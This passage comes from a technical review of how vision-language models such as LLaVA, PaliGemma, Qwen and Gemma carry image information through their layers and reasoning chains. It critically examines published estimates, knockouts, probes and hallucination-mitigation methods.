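$$S=I(X_V,X_L;Y)-I(X_L;Y)-I(X_V;Y)+R$$

The experiments used LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B with the same six kinds of GQA question, and at least 900 examples of each. In both models, vision-unique information peaked near the start for most kinds of question and then declined. Language-unique information dipped around layer 13 and rose steeply from about layer 19. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the final layer gave these values in bits (the last column is calculated from the others):

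| Kind of question | Redundant | Language-unique | Vision-unique | Synergy | Synergy as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose an attribute | 1.13 | 14.18 | 2.01 | 1.71 | 9.0% |
| Choose a category | 7.74 | 15.40 | 5.31 | 3.54 | 11.1% |
| Choose a relation | 0.13 | 18.83 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 3.2% |
| Compare attributes | 0.22 | 24.54 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 3.2% |
| Logic, yes or no | 0.07 | 12.62 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 2.6% |
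| Query an attribute | 0.03 | 22.70 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 2.5% |

Wu and colleagues summarise this as about 82% language-unique, about 6% vision-unique and less than 2% synergy. The synergy figure does not match their table, where synergy makes up 2.5% to 11% of the total. They call the pattern "modal transduction", in which early layers inject visual evidence and later ones turn it into language representations. The curves for the two models correlate at 0.93 to 0.98 across layers. This agreement isn't trivial, because LLaVA-1.6 handles higher resolutions and up to four times as many image tokens. However, the models share a vision encoder and a family of language models, and the same estimator produced both sets of curves.

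### What "language-unique" means

The 82% can include information that came from the picture, so it doesn't measure how much of the answer comes from language alone. In the example of the cars, once the question tokens have attended to the image, their states can contain both the colour in the question and the colour of the car. The question states then predict the answer perfectly, while the image states still don't predict it at all, because they contain the car's colour but not the question. The whole bit now counts as language-unique information instead of synergy, although the answer depends on the photo as much as before.

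"Language-unique" therefore describes where information is, not where it came from. Transduction is compatible with this, but Wu and colleagues also label the attribute queries "pure language" because their vision-unique information is zero. Some of these queries ask where a dog is in the picture, which nobody can answer reliably without seeing the picture.

The final-layer shares also describe states that have no effect on the answer, because after the final layer only the state at the last position matters. In the knockouts by Zhang and colleagues, the question tokens took in the image information in the lower layers, well before the steep rise in language-unique information. That rise may therefore reflect further processing of information the question tokens already had, or preparation of the output.

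### Can the estimates be trusted?

Averaging over tokens discards much of the spatial layout. If two patches swapped their states, the average would stay the same, so the average keeps location only where a patch's own state encodes its position. This may be why vision-unique information is zero for questions about where something is. Wu and colleagues got similar curves when they weighted the question tokens by attention or took the maximum in each dimension instead of the average, but a maximum also ignores the order of patches.

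The Gaussian step is likely to miss the kind of synergy that matters here. Suppose the photo is coded +1 for a red car and −1 for a blue one, and the question is coded the same way for the colour it names. The answer is yes when the product of the two numbers is +1. Neither number correlates with the answer, nor does any weighted sum of them, so the Gaussian formula gives zero bits of synergy when the true value is one bit. The two flows generally wouldn't fix this, because each transforms only one source. Low estimated synergy is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't combine the question with the picture.

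The flows can also create a dependence between the states and $Y$ that was not there. An invertible transformation preserves the mutual information between two variables if it acts on each separately, but the paper's appendix describes flows that transform the states and $Y$ together. For example, the map from two independent numbers $x$ and $y$ to $x$ and $x+y$ is invertible, but the new pair is correlated.

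The reported values also conflict with the definitions. Because $R$ is the smaller of two numbers, subtracting it from both must leave at least one of the unique terms at zero, but both unique terms are positive in five of the table's six rows. Taking the minimum separately for each value of $Y$ would allow this, so the actual computation may differ from the printed formula.

The totals are also hard to accept. The main text defines $Y$ as the task label, and a yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, but the total for the logic questions is 13.62 bits. The appendix defines $Y$ as the model's score for the correct answer, which can carry more than one bit, but under the Gaussian formula, 13.62 bits would mean that the states explain all but about six billionths of the variance in that score. Wu and colleagues warn against taking the absolute numbers at face value and present the four parts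 as stand-ins for the true quantities, but the percentages depend on the same numbers.

They also ran a knockout experiment that blocked attention from question tokens to image tokens at all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.6-7B. They predicted that vision-unique information would rise because it was "trapped", and that synergy and the total would rise too. All three rose for only two of the six kinds of question. For questions about relations, vision-unique information rose by 18%, synergy by 26% and the total by 8.6%. Some of the other changes are no larger than the noise. For example, synergy for choosing a category fell by 3.9% under knockout, but the paper gives the value without knockout as 3.30 bits in one table and 3.50 in another, a difference of about 6%.

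The change in language-unique information is a more informative test. The block stops the question tokens from receiving anything from the image, so their states depend only on text. If most of the language-unique information had come from the image by this route, it should have collapsed, but it rose by 3.8–9.5% for three kinds of question and fell by at most 3.3% for the others. Either the text alone accounted for nearly all of it, or the estimator barely responds to image content in the question states. The second seems more likely, given the problems with the estimates. Zhang and colleagues measured a fall of about 60% in answer probability, which is much stronger evidence that image content passes through the question tokens.

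### Text states change while image states stay still

Another way to follow the forward pass is to compare how much each layer changes the image states and the text states. *Process then Retrieve* does this mainly for PaliGemma-3B, which has 18 layers and turns each picture into 1,024 image tokens. Both groups change sharply at layer 0 and little in the next six layers. At layer 7 the updates to the text states jump in size, while those to the image states stay flat. Updates to both grow gradually from layer 8 to 14 and steeply in layers 15 to 17. The final layer changes the text states much more than the image states.

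The image states also keep nearly the same direction from one layer to the next until about layer 11. Their cosine similarity then falls to about 0.91 between layers 14 and 15, an angle of roughly 24 degrees. Some of the late growth in update length may come from the states themselves getting longer, since the study doesn't divide each update's length by the length of the incoming state.

To test whether these changes affect the output, the study replaced the states in layers 15–17 with those from layers 2–4. It measured the effect as KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of output probabilities are identical. The average divergence was 0.20 for image states and 34.23 for text states. The study concludes that visual representations barely change and stay dormant while the model processes the text, until it retrieves them in the last layers.

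A simpler explanation for the patching results is that the late layers hardly attend to the image any more, so replacing the image states there has little effect, however much they have changed. Patching the same early image states into the middle layers had a larger effect, with an average divergence of 0.89. This fits the simpler explanation better than the claim that image states stay the same throughout. The text patch overwrote the last position along with the rest of the prompt, erasing most of what the model had computed about the answer, so a large effect was almost certain.

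Attention weights provide the other main argument for late retrieval. In PaliGemma-3B, the last position gives each image token an average weight of 0.0002 to 0.0009 in most layers, with a peak of 0.0013 at layer 16. Over 1,024 image tokens, the peak would add up to 1.33, but all the weights together can total only 1, so the published averages cannot be right as described. The study also suppressed the 20 attention heads (the parallel units of an attention sublayer) that put most weight on the image. The share of captions that a second model rated as accurate then fell from 83% to 66%, but its rating of answers to questions stayed at 68%.

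The same experiments on two other models gave similar results, though with different timing. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the text states jump at layer 1 instead of layer 7. In PaliGemma2-10B, the updates to image states grow as large as those to text states around layer 25 of 42 and exceed them in the final layer. Patching early image states into the last layers had little effect on the output probabilities of either model. For text, the effect depended on the source layer. In PaliGemma2-10B, patching in states from layers 2–6 lowered the correct answer's score by 16.70, but states from layers 18–22 lowered it by only 0.21. This model has evidently almost finished processing the text halfway through its layers. All of these results come from at most 100–200 samples.

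Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, found the same pattern in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Using measurements they call the VLM Reliability Probe, they report that updates to image tokens are small from layer 5 to layer 28 and surge in layers 29–31. They describe the visual stream as dormant in layers 5–28 and treat the attention map as a stale record of what the model saw earlier. But attention copies information from a position without changing the state there. In the LLaVA knockouts, the question tokens depended on the image in layers where the image tokens' states barely changed. Small updates at the image positions mean that the model isn't rewriting the visual information, but it can still use it.

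The paper plots these updates only for LLaVA, so its comparison with the other two models, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B, relies on the logit lens. At each layer, it computes the truth margin, which is the score of the correct word minus that of its strongest competitor. In LLaVA, the margin changed little until about halfway through the layers, and what the paper calls visual integration peaked at layer 24 of 32. It peaked at layer 14 of 18 in PaliGemma and at layer 27 of 28 in Qwen2-VL. In Qwen2-VL, the margin repeatedly rose and fell.

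The peaks for LLaVA and PaliGemma are at almost the same relative depth, 75% and 78%, although Mann and colleagues call LLaVA a late-fusion model and PaliGemma an early-fusion model. Both models also feed projected image vectors into the first layer of a language model. A clearer difference is that PaliGemma's image tokens can attend to the question.

### Why hidden states predicted errors better than attention

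Mann and colleagues tested whether a sharply focused attention map is, as many people assume, a sign that the model has attended to the right part of the image and will answer correctly. They used POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. They measured each attention map's entropy, which is low when attention is concentrated, and counted its separate clusters. For comparison, they trained probes to predict from a hidden state whether the answer would be correct. They also sampled ten answers per question and measured how often the most common one occurred.

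The scores below are AUROCs. An AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Predictor of correctness | LLaVA-1.5-7B | PaliGemma-3B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the attention map | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Model's stated probability | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Truth margin | 0.722 | 0.701 | 0.634 |
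| Probe trained on the most predictive layer's states | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |

Attention still matters for the answer, since masking the 30% of image patches that received the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. But an attention map shows only where the model attends, not what information it copies from there or how later layers use that information. The map alone also can't show whether the answer is right. Attention was sharply focused on the right object in about 15% of 100 sampled LLaVA failures, and it was scattered in about 22% of correct cases, mostly on questions about the whole scene, such as whether the day is rainy.

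Even a patch's location is only a rough guide to whether it matters. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) systematically removed image tokens in LLaVA models and found that only a sparse subset of the tokens covering the main object contributed to the transfer of information into text. Many tokens with high attention weights contributed little.

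Part of the gap in the table comes from training, since the probes learned from labelled examples while entropy and the cluster count are fixed formulas. When Mann and colleagues trained a network on LLaVA's full attention maps from all 32 layers, its AUROC reached 0.725, compared with 0.620 for a linear probe on the final hidden state. The choice of layer thus seems to matter a lot, but the paper recommends layer 31 for LLaVA and elsewhere treats that layer as the final one, so it's unclear how the best probe could reach 0.956 when the probe on the final hidden state reached only 0.620.

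A probe can also predict correctness well without detecting visual evidence. If most of a model's errors on POPE are false claims that an object is present, a probe can do better than chance just by detecting that the model is about to answer yes. The probe's advantage over the stated probability also varies by benchmark. Across four benchmarks and three models, the probe did better in seven of twelve comparisons. For PaliGemma on VQAv2, a set of general questions about photographs, the stated probability scored 0.892 and the probe 0.795.

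The models also seemed to differ in how widely they spread the information that predicts whether their answers are correct. Setting the five most predictive dimensions of LLaVA's layer 31 to zero lowered accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5%, while zeroing five random ones did not change it. Mann and colleagues call this a fragile bottleneck, but the drop was only four of 200 questions. On 100 questions, zeroing about half the dimensions of one late layer lowered PaliGemma's accuracy by one percentage point and did not change Qwen2-VL's. Qwen2-VL started at only 55%, though, so it had less room to fall.

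### Which findings hold beyond LLaVA

The partial information decomposition used only LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6. Zhang and colleagues observed the split between general and object-specific transfer in four models, all from the LLaVA family. The quiet middle of the image stream also appears in PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, and probing experiments on Qwen2-VL found the same broad order of stages. A single hidden state also predicts errors strongly in Qwen2-VL, but not in PaliGemma. None of these experiments covers Qwen3-VL, where the first three layers also add new encoder features at the image positions.

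The route through the question tokens also appears in a newer and larger model. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which has 64 layers, on counting questions that it had to answer without a chain of thought. They used artificial scenes of six or seven coloured shapes and photographs from the TallyQA counting benchmark. Blocking the answer tokens from the image did not reduce accuracy at any layer they tried. Blocking the question tokens from the image did reduce accuracy when the block began early enough.

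The block lowered accuracy if it began before about layer 44 for the artificial scenes, or before about layer 24 for the photographs. In the same model, the question tokens therefore kept receiving useful information from the image through much deeper layers when the task was counting in artificial scenes. Layer 44 is also far deeper than the layers where the transfers occurred in LLaVA-1.5-13B, but the two methods differ. Zhang and colleagues blocked nine layers and left the others open, so later layers could supply what the blocked ones had missed. Osaka and colleagues blocked every layer from the cutoff onwards, which makes a late contribution easier to detect.

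## How do hidden states move from token to token while the model reasons?

The hidden state at token 300 of a chain of thought may differ from the state at token 20 because the model has drawn more information from the image, because it has worked something out, or because the two tokens are different words. Comparing two runs with identical text rules out the last explanation.

### The same reasoning with and without the image

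Li, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token-Level Policy Optimization for Multimodal Chain-of-Thought*, made this comparison with Qwen2.5-VL-3B on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. They sampled eight responses per problem. They then fed the same question and response through the model without the diagram, and measured the run-to-run shift at each response token $t$:

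$$D_t=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left\|h^{\text{with}}_{l,t}-h^{\text{without}}_{l,t}\right\|_2$$

$L$ is the number of layers, so $D_t$ is the average distance between the token's two states across all layers. State vectors get longer with depth, so the late layers probably contribute most of $D_t$.

Li and colleagues then ranked the tokens by visual similarity, the average cosine between a token's states and the states of all image tokens, and separately by entropy, the model's uncertainty about its next word. When the diagram was missing, tokens with high visual similarity shifted much more than tokens with high entropy. The high-similarity tokens were mostly words for geometric objects and spatial attributes, while the high-entropy tokens were mostly words that introduce a check, a correction or a new line of analysis. But nouns such as "triangle" might shift more than these words under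 any large change to the prompt. Deleting a sentence of the question instead of the diagram would test this.

Visual similarity was also higher on average in correct responses than in incorrect ones, and the difference came from the tokens with the highest similarity. Li and colleagues used visual similarity as a training signal, giving more credit to visually similar tokens during reinforcement learning. With a small adjustment for entropy, this method gave the 3B model an average score of 36.7% on geometry and logic tests, compared with 32.6% for GRPO, a standard method that credits every token in a response equally. When they calculated similarity from only one band of layers, layers 11–20 worked best, which agrees with single-pass experiments where the middle layers were important. But visual similarity could improve training without accurately measuring how much a token depends on the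 image.

Other researchers compare the model's predictions in the two runs instead of its hidden states. *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (2026) did this for about 1.05 million reasoning tokens from Geometry3K problems. The top 3.2% of tokens accounted for 74.1% of the total difference, and their average difference was nearly 90 times that of the other tokens. Ranking tokens by a noisy estimate and then summing the same estimate exaggerates the top tokens' share, but *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) also found a long-tailed distribution on MathVerse, another set of visual math problems. These results suggest that most tokens in a chain of thought would be about as likely without the image, given the tokens before them.

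Comparing predictions and comparing hidden states may place the image's effect at different tokens. If the response contains "AB = 6", the model predicts the 6 from the state at the equals sign, so a comparison of predictions assigns the effect to the 6. A comparison of states may place it one token earlier, at the equals sign, because the state at the 6 has the 6 as its input with or without the diagram.

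### What fixing the text leaves uncontrolled

The model wrote the fixed text while it had the image, so the text can contain information from the image. Suppose the model sees a diagram of a right-angled triangle and writes "AB is 6 and BC is 8, so AC is 10", taking the first two lengths from the diagram. In the run without the diagram, the model can still attend to the 6 and the 8 in the text and calculate the 10. The shift near the end of the sentence may therefore be small, even though the 10 depends on the diagram as much as the 6 and the 8 do.

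$D_t$ therefore measures what direct access to the image adds to the text so far, not how much of the state originally came from the image. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) describes the reasoning tokens of text models as an external state, the only thing that persists from one generation step to the next. In a vision-language model the image persists too, but the tokens have the same role. Once the model has written down a length, later steps can use it without going back to the image.

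Removing the image also creates an unnatural input. The model would rarely write about a particular triangle without having received one, and this mismatch may itself disturb the states. Removal also changes the positions of later tokens and redistributes the attention that the image tokens received. *Reinforcing Multimodal Reasoning via Token-Level Perception-Grounded Advantage Estimation* (2026) masks a random 60% of the image patches instead, which should avoid most of these side effects. But the remaining 40% may still show enough of a simple diagram to answer the question, so a small difference under masking is weaker evidence that the token doesn't need the image. Replacing the image with a diagram of the same size from another problem would keep the positions and attention more comparable without supplying the evidence.

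### A grid of changes by layer and token

Work on text-only reasoning models offers a more general way to track states within one run. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, calculate two distances for every generated token and layer:

$$\Delta_{\text{time}}[t,l]=\|h_{l,t}-h_{l,t-1}\|_2$$

$$\Delta_{\text{layer}}[t,l]=\|h_{l,t}-h_{l-1,t}\|_2$$

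The token-to-token and layer-to-layer shifts together form a grid that shows where and when the states change most. To compare responses of different lengths, Furuya and Tanimura stretched or compressed each one to a common scale.

In the small reasoning model Qwen3-0.6B, hidden states tended to shift farther, both from token to token and from layer to layer, in correct responses to mathematics problems than in incorrect ones, especially near the end. The difference in token-to-token shifts appeared in many of the higher layers, while the difference in layer-to-layer shifts appeared in only a few. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, showed little difference of either kind. In Qwen3-0.6B, the gap was large for mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology questions and much smaller for history and law.

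Furuya and Tanimura condensed the grid into one number per response, which they call StALT:

$$W[t,l]=\frac{\exp(\Delta_{\text{layer}}[t,l]/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(\Delta_{\text{layer}}[t,k]/\tau)}$$

$$\mathrm{StALT}=\operatorname{mean}_{t}\Big(\sum_{l}W[t,l]\,\Delta_{\text{time}}[t,l]\Big)$$

The mean covers every generated token after the first. For each token, $W$ gives more weight to layers that change the state more, and the constant $\tau$ controls how strongly. With the default $\tau=1$, a layer whose update is 10 units longer than another's gets about 22,000 times as much weight. Since updates in large models can easily differ by that much, a token's score may come almost entirely from one layer.

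On MATH-500, a set of math problems, StALT predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.74 for Qwen3-8B and 0.69 for Qwen3-4B. Rating shorter responses as more likely to be correct gave 0.70 and 0.71. StALT still had some predictive value among Qwen3-4B responses of similar length, so it isn't only a proxy for length.

StALT does not always rise with accuracy either. It rose when Furuya and Tanimura switched on Qwen3-4B's thinking mode. When they trained the model on worked solutions to the test problems, StALT fell steadily while accuracy rose slightly. They interpret StALT as a sign of internal reasoning, which they think is less necessary after training on the solutions.

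Word choice could also explain part of these results. Furuya and Tanimura leave out the input layer, where states differ only by word, but each token's input embedding remains part of its state at every later layer. A response with more varied wording could therefore score higher without any more reasoning.

*Tracing the Traces* (2025), also about text-only reasoning, reduces the effect of single words by averaging the states within each segment of the response. It distinguishes the drift between the first and last segments from the cumulative change along the way. If a model tries an approach, abandons it and returns to its starting point, the cumulative change is large but the drift is close to zero.

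### Larger shifts at hallucinated words

In these text models, larger token-to-token shifts accompanied correct answers. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Alignment Compensation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*, found the opposite in image descriptions. They asked LLaVA-1.5 to describe photographs from CHAIR, a test that compares the objects in a description with those annotated in the picture. They compared the model's words for objects in the picture with its words for objects that were not there.

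Their measure first applies a softmax across the dimensions of each state, which turns its values into positive numbers that sum to one. If $p$ and $q$ are the results for two neighbouring tokens at the same layer, the shift is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p\,\|\,q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$$

The divergence between $p$ and $q$ is 0 when they are identical and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 (with natural logarithms) when they don't overlap. Hallucinated object words diverged more from the preceding token than correct ones did, and the large divergences were concentrated in middle-to-late layers. Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared neighbouring layers at the same token.

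The softmax makes this measure insensitive to small but important differences. For the red and blue cars, with states (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), the softmax puts 99.98% of the total on the first dimension both times, so the divergence is about 0.00002. The divergence is large mostly when different dimensions become the largest, whether or not they contain visual evidence.

Hallucinated and correct words may also differ in how common they are, where they occur in the description and which words precede them, and any of these could affect the shift. Yu and colleagues illustrate the layer-to-layer pattern with maps of both image and text tokens, in which hallucinated cases again show more regions of high divergence. But LLaVA-1.5's image-token states don't change as it writes, so any difference in those states must come from the picture or the prompt. Perhaps cluttered pictures produce both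 larger divergences and more hallucinations.

Dynamic Alignment Compensation reduces large shifts in hidden states while the model generates. If a state's divergence from the previous token's state exceeds 0.3, the method moves it 30% of the way back towards the previous token's corrected state. If its divergence from the previous layer's state exceeds 0.5, the method adds 20% of the previous layer's state to it. If $h$ is the previous layer's state and $\Delta$ is the current layer's update, this second correction changes $h+\Delta$ to $1.2h+\Delta$, which makes the update about a sixth smaller relative to $h$.

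On CHAIR, the share of sentences with a hallucinated object fell from 47.6% to 28.2%. The descriptions also became shorter, and recall of the objects actually in the images fell from 80.6% to 72.0%. Hallucinated objects per 100 tokens fell from 1.12 to 0.58, so shorter text doesn't explain the whole improvement. On POPE's object questions, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 79.8% to 87.3%, but the accuracy of four newer models changed by 0.3 percentage points or less.

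These results show that damping the states can reduce hallucinations in LLaVA-1.5, but they don't show that the shifts consisted of lost visual evidence. Yu and colleagues tested the two corrections separately on MM-Vet, a benchmark of general visual abilities, and each raised the score by about two points. The CHAIR result comes from applying both together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of token-to-token drift. The drop in recall suggests that the method also suppresses some changes that bring correct objects into the description.

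### Four visual judgments and a question that combines them

Descriptions of photographs involve little reasoning. Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026), in *From Perception to Integration*, designed a task where the model has to combine several things from the picture, so that its states should change for a good reason. They tested two Qwen3.5 models and two Gemma 4 models on artificial images, beginning with four separate judgments:

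- Feature binding: name the colour of an outlined shape among four to eight objects.
- Numerosity: decide which side of a dividing line has more dots.
- Spatial relations: decide whether one outlined object is to the left or right of another, or above or below it.
- Amodal completion: identify a shape that is 25–65% hidden behind another object.

In the Composite task, the model decides which side of a dividing line has more red circles. Each side contains 8–12 partly hidden red or blue shapes. The model must recognise each shape, match it with its colour, assign it to a side and compare the two counts.

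Composite images come in matched pairs with opposite answers. Xu and colleagues moved the colours between shapes but kept the positions, sizes, hidden parts and total numbers of each colour and shape the same. A model that always answers "left" gets half of the images right but none of the pairs. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the average over the four separate judgments in the first column:

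| Model | Four judgments, direct | Composite, direct | Composite, with reasoning | Both images of a pair, direct | Both images of a pair, with reasoning | Reasoning runs cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.6 | 58.5 | 80.0 | 26.0 | 67.0 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.4 | 66.5 | 94.0 | 36.0 | 89.0 | 5.5 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 87.5 | 52.0 | 73.5 | 7.0 | 57.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 87.2 | 57.5 | 54.5 | 15.0 | 34.0 | 42.0 |

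Without reasoning, the models averaged 87.2–91.4% on the separate judgments, where guessing would give 31.3%. On the Composite task they averaged 58.6%, where guessing would give 50%. They got both images of a pair right 21.0% of the time, less than the 25% expected from independent guesses. Gemma-4-E4B got exactly one image right in 90 of the 100 pairs, so it evidently gave both images the same answer in those pairs. Reasoning raised the average share of pairs with both images right to 61.8%.

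Gemma-4-12B's accuracy on single images fell with reasoning, but 84 of its 200 runs reached the length limit without an answer. It was correct in 109 of at most 116 completed runs, or about 94%, and Qwen3.5-4B was correct in 160 of at most 162. Most of these two models' errors were therefore missing answers, although the unfinished runs may have involved harder images.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the Composite task is hard because it requires combining the judgments, but accumulated recognition errors could also make it hard. The models misidentified 19–27% of the partly hidden shapes in the separate test. At that rate, they would misjudge roughly three to six of the 16–24 shapes in a Composite image, although deciding whether a shape is a circle may be easier than choosing among four options. In either case, the models usually lacked a reliable answer before they started reasoning.

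### Probes and patches before reasoning

Xu and colleagues tested whether the image-token states contain the four separate judgments by averaging these states at each layer and training a linear probe to predict the correct answer. The probes recovered all four judgments from several layers. They worked well for numerosity and hidden shapes, but less consistently across layers for colours and spatial relations. Averaging over the image discards much of the layout, which may explain some of this inconsistency. Control probes on the question tokens, from runs without an image, stayed near chance on three tasks. They did better on hidden shapes because the options listed in the question partly revealed the answer.

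In the patching experiment, Xu and colleagues replaced all the image-token states of one picture with those of its matched partner at a chosen layer, and counted how often this moved the scores towards the partner's answer. They then subtracted the count for a control patch, which came from a different pair's picture with the same answer as the original. The matched patch had a consistent advantage in early and middle layers. Its advantage was less consistent at the last layer they tested, although some answers could still be read from the image states there. The late image states thus still contained visual information after the model had largely stopped drawing on them, as expected from the LLaVA knockouts.

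For three of the tasks, these causal results come from only 18–25 pairs per model, because the selection required correct answers to both pictures. The measure counts how often the scores moved, so a tiny movement counts as much as a changed answer. Xu and colleagues also patched only the separate judgments without reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show which states the model uses while it reasons about a Composite image.

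### When the combined answer becomes available

To follow the Composite answer through the chain of thought, Xu and colleagues took hidden states at five checkpoints: the last prompt token, the points one third and two thirds of the way through the reasoning, the last reasoning token, and the token just before the final choice. They used a separate probe at each checkpoint to predict the correct side from the hidden state. They also cut the reasoning off at each checkpoint, added a fixed prompt for the answer, and recorded which side the model then preferred. The probes test whether the answer can be read from a single state, while the cutoff test measures what they call answer readiness, which is whether the model can already answer from the image and the reasoning so far.

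Before the models began reasoning, neither test was consistently accurate across them. Both improved as the reasoning went on and were highly accurate at the last reasoning token in all four models. The answer was often available well before the model stopped reasoning, and the two Qwen models and Gemma-4-12B could answer from a chain of thought cut off earlier than Gemma-4-E4B could. From the last reasoning token to the final choice, accuracy stayed high in the Qwen models but fell in both Gemma models.

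If a probe can read the answer from a hidden state near the end of reasoning, the state may not have combined the visual information itself. By then the chain of thought may include a phrase such as "the left side has more", and the probe can succeed by detecting the word "left". This is likely for Gemma-4-E4B, because Xu and colleagues used layer 1 for that model. They selected each model's layer by how well it represented the answer before reasoning. A state this close to the input is much more likely to contain a word copied from earlier text than a new count of partly hidden circles.

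The test with shortened reasoning has the same ambiguity. The model has the image and the text at every checkpoint, so it may be using a count it has already written down, comparing the shapes again, or both. Xu and colleagues also analysed only pairs where both runs produced a valid answer, which removes many of the cases where reasoning failed.

### Stopping when the answer is ready

Xu and colleagues used answer readiness to decide when to end the reasoning early. Every 256 tokens, a small linear detector takes as input the current hidden state, its change since the previous check and the length of the reasoning so far. If the detector predicts that the model would now answer correctly, the software ends the reasoning and prompts the model for its answer. They trained the detector on labelled examples from two question sets, MMStar and RealWorldQA, and tested it on held-out questions from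 the same sets.

| Average of four models | Accuracy, full reasoning | Accuracy, early stopping | Tokens, full reasoning | Tokens, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar | 61.69% | 64.82% | 1,650 | 345 |
| RealWorldQA | 66.01% | 69.31% | 1,151 | 293 |

The stopping rule shortened reasoning by 79.1% on MMStar and 74.5% on RealWorldQA, and average accuracy rose by 3.13 and 3.30 percentage points, respectively. Much of the gain came from questions where full reasoning never reached an answer. On MMStar, Qwen3.5-4B gained 96 correct answers on questions where its full reasoning had run out of tokens. It lost 95 on questions where its full reasoning had finished, so some of the reasoning that the rule cut off was useful.

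The result is also only weak evidence that the detector recognises a ready answer from changes in the hidden state. On MMStar, it stopped the two Qwen models at the first check on more than 94% of questions, so a fixed limit of 256 tokens would have produced nearly the same runs. The first check has no earlier state to compare with, so the software substitutes a vector of zeros, and the "change" is just the current state. In Gemma-4-E4B, where the detector intervened on only about a quarter of the MMStar questions, accuracy rose by 0.60 points on MMStar and fell by 1.05 points on RealWorldQA.

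### Drift compared with what the state gained

The Composite task shows why distance from an earlier state is a poor measure of lost visual evidence. At the last prompt token, the probes could not reliably read the correct side from the hidden state. By the last reasoning token they could, and the models could usually give the right answer. A state that stayed close to its starting point would have lacked that answer. The new information may have come partly from text the model had written, but much of that text described shapes and colours in the picture.

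A measure of drift therefore needs to track what the state gained as well as what it lost. In the Composite task, a researcher could train one set of probes to read details, such as the number of red circles on the left, and another to read which side has more. If the details become harder to read while the comparison becomes easier, the model has probably replaced the details with a conclusion drawn from them. If both become harder to read, the state at that position has lost evidence, though the model may still hold it at other positions.

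The probes would also need a comparison run with the same text but no image, as in the experiment by Li and colleagues. If they can recover the correct side equally well in both runs, that information could come from the written reasoning alone. If they can recover it only with the image, the model is still adding visual information at that point. *Look Again, Think Slowly* (2025) reports that attention to the image falls as the response grows, but this could happen either because the model loses visual information or because the text already contains the relevant details.

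## How long does the model go on using the image itself?

A model may still depend on the image after its attention to it falls. Researchers can test how long it does by removing the image at later and later points in the reasoning.

### Removing the image from a long chain of thought

Sun, Sun and colleagues ran this test on QVQ-72B-Preview, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, in *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning* (2025). They used MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical questions about diagrams, charts and other pictures, and left out the 30.9% of questions that the model could answer from the question text alone. They let the model reason normally, then divided each chain of thought into eight equal parts. They then removed the image, gave the model the question and the first part of its reasoning, or the first two parts,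 and so on, and let it finish.

On the remaining questions, accuracy was 43.1% with the image present throughout and 40.9% when it was removed halfway through. Removing it early lowered accuracy by about 20%. Sun and colleagues call the model's declining use of the image visual forgetting. Attention to the image also declined, with little left after roughly the first fifth of the response.

The paper gives the loss as proportional to $e^{-k}$, where $k$ is the number of eighths the model completed with the image. This formula can't hold exactly, because it would shrink the loss by a factor of 55 over the first four eighths, and a loss of 2.2 points at the midpoint would then imply a loss of 120 points at the start. The model's dependence on the image therefore fades more slowly than the formula implies.

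Sun and colleagues conclude that the model relies too much on its own text in the second half of its reasoning. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) also finds that attention to the image falls to negligible levels, and calls visual forgetting the fundamental cause limiting multimodal reasoning. But we would also expect removing the image at the midpoint to reduce accuracy only slightly if the model had already written down the details it needed. Some chains of thought may also have reached their answer by then, as happened in the Composite task. And the model got 57% of these questions wrong even with the image, so removing it could lower accuracy only on the other 43%.

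In this test, the model processes the partial reasoning again as a prompt without the image, so the hidden states of the question and reasoning tokens can contain only the visual information that the words express. A loss of 2.2 points therefore means that the words alone were nearly enough to reach the same accuracy.

However, the test measures only what the model gained from the image in the second half of its normal reasoning, and it may have been able to gain more. If the model misread a length early on and never checked it, removing the image afterwards would not lower its accuracy, but a second look might have corrected the mistake. This is the best argument for treating the decline as a fault, and the remedy that Sun and colleagues propose depends on it.

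### Bringing the image back

The remedy, Take-along Visual Conditioning, changes both training and inference. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2-VL, an open vision-language model, on about 200,000 correct chains of thought from QVQ. They inserted the image a second time halfway through the training examples, after a bridging sentence such as "Let me see the image again", and had the model describe it again. When the finished model reasons, the software reinserts the image in the same way, after averaging each 4-by-4 block of image features into one, which leaves a sixteenth as many image tokens.

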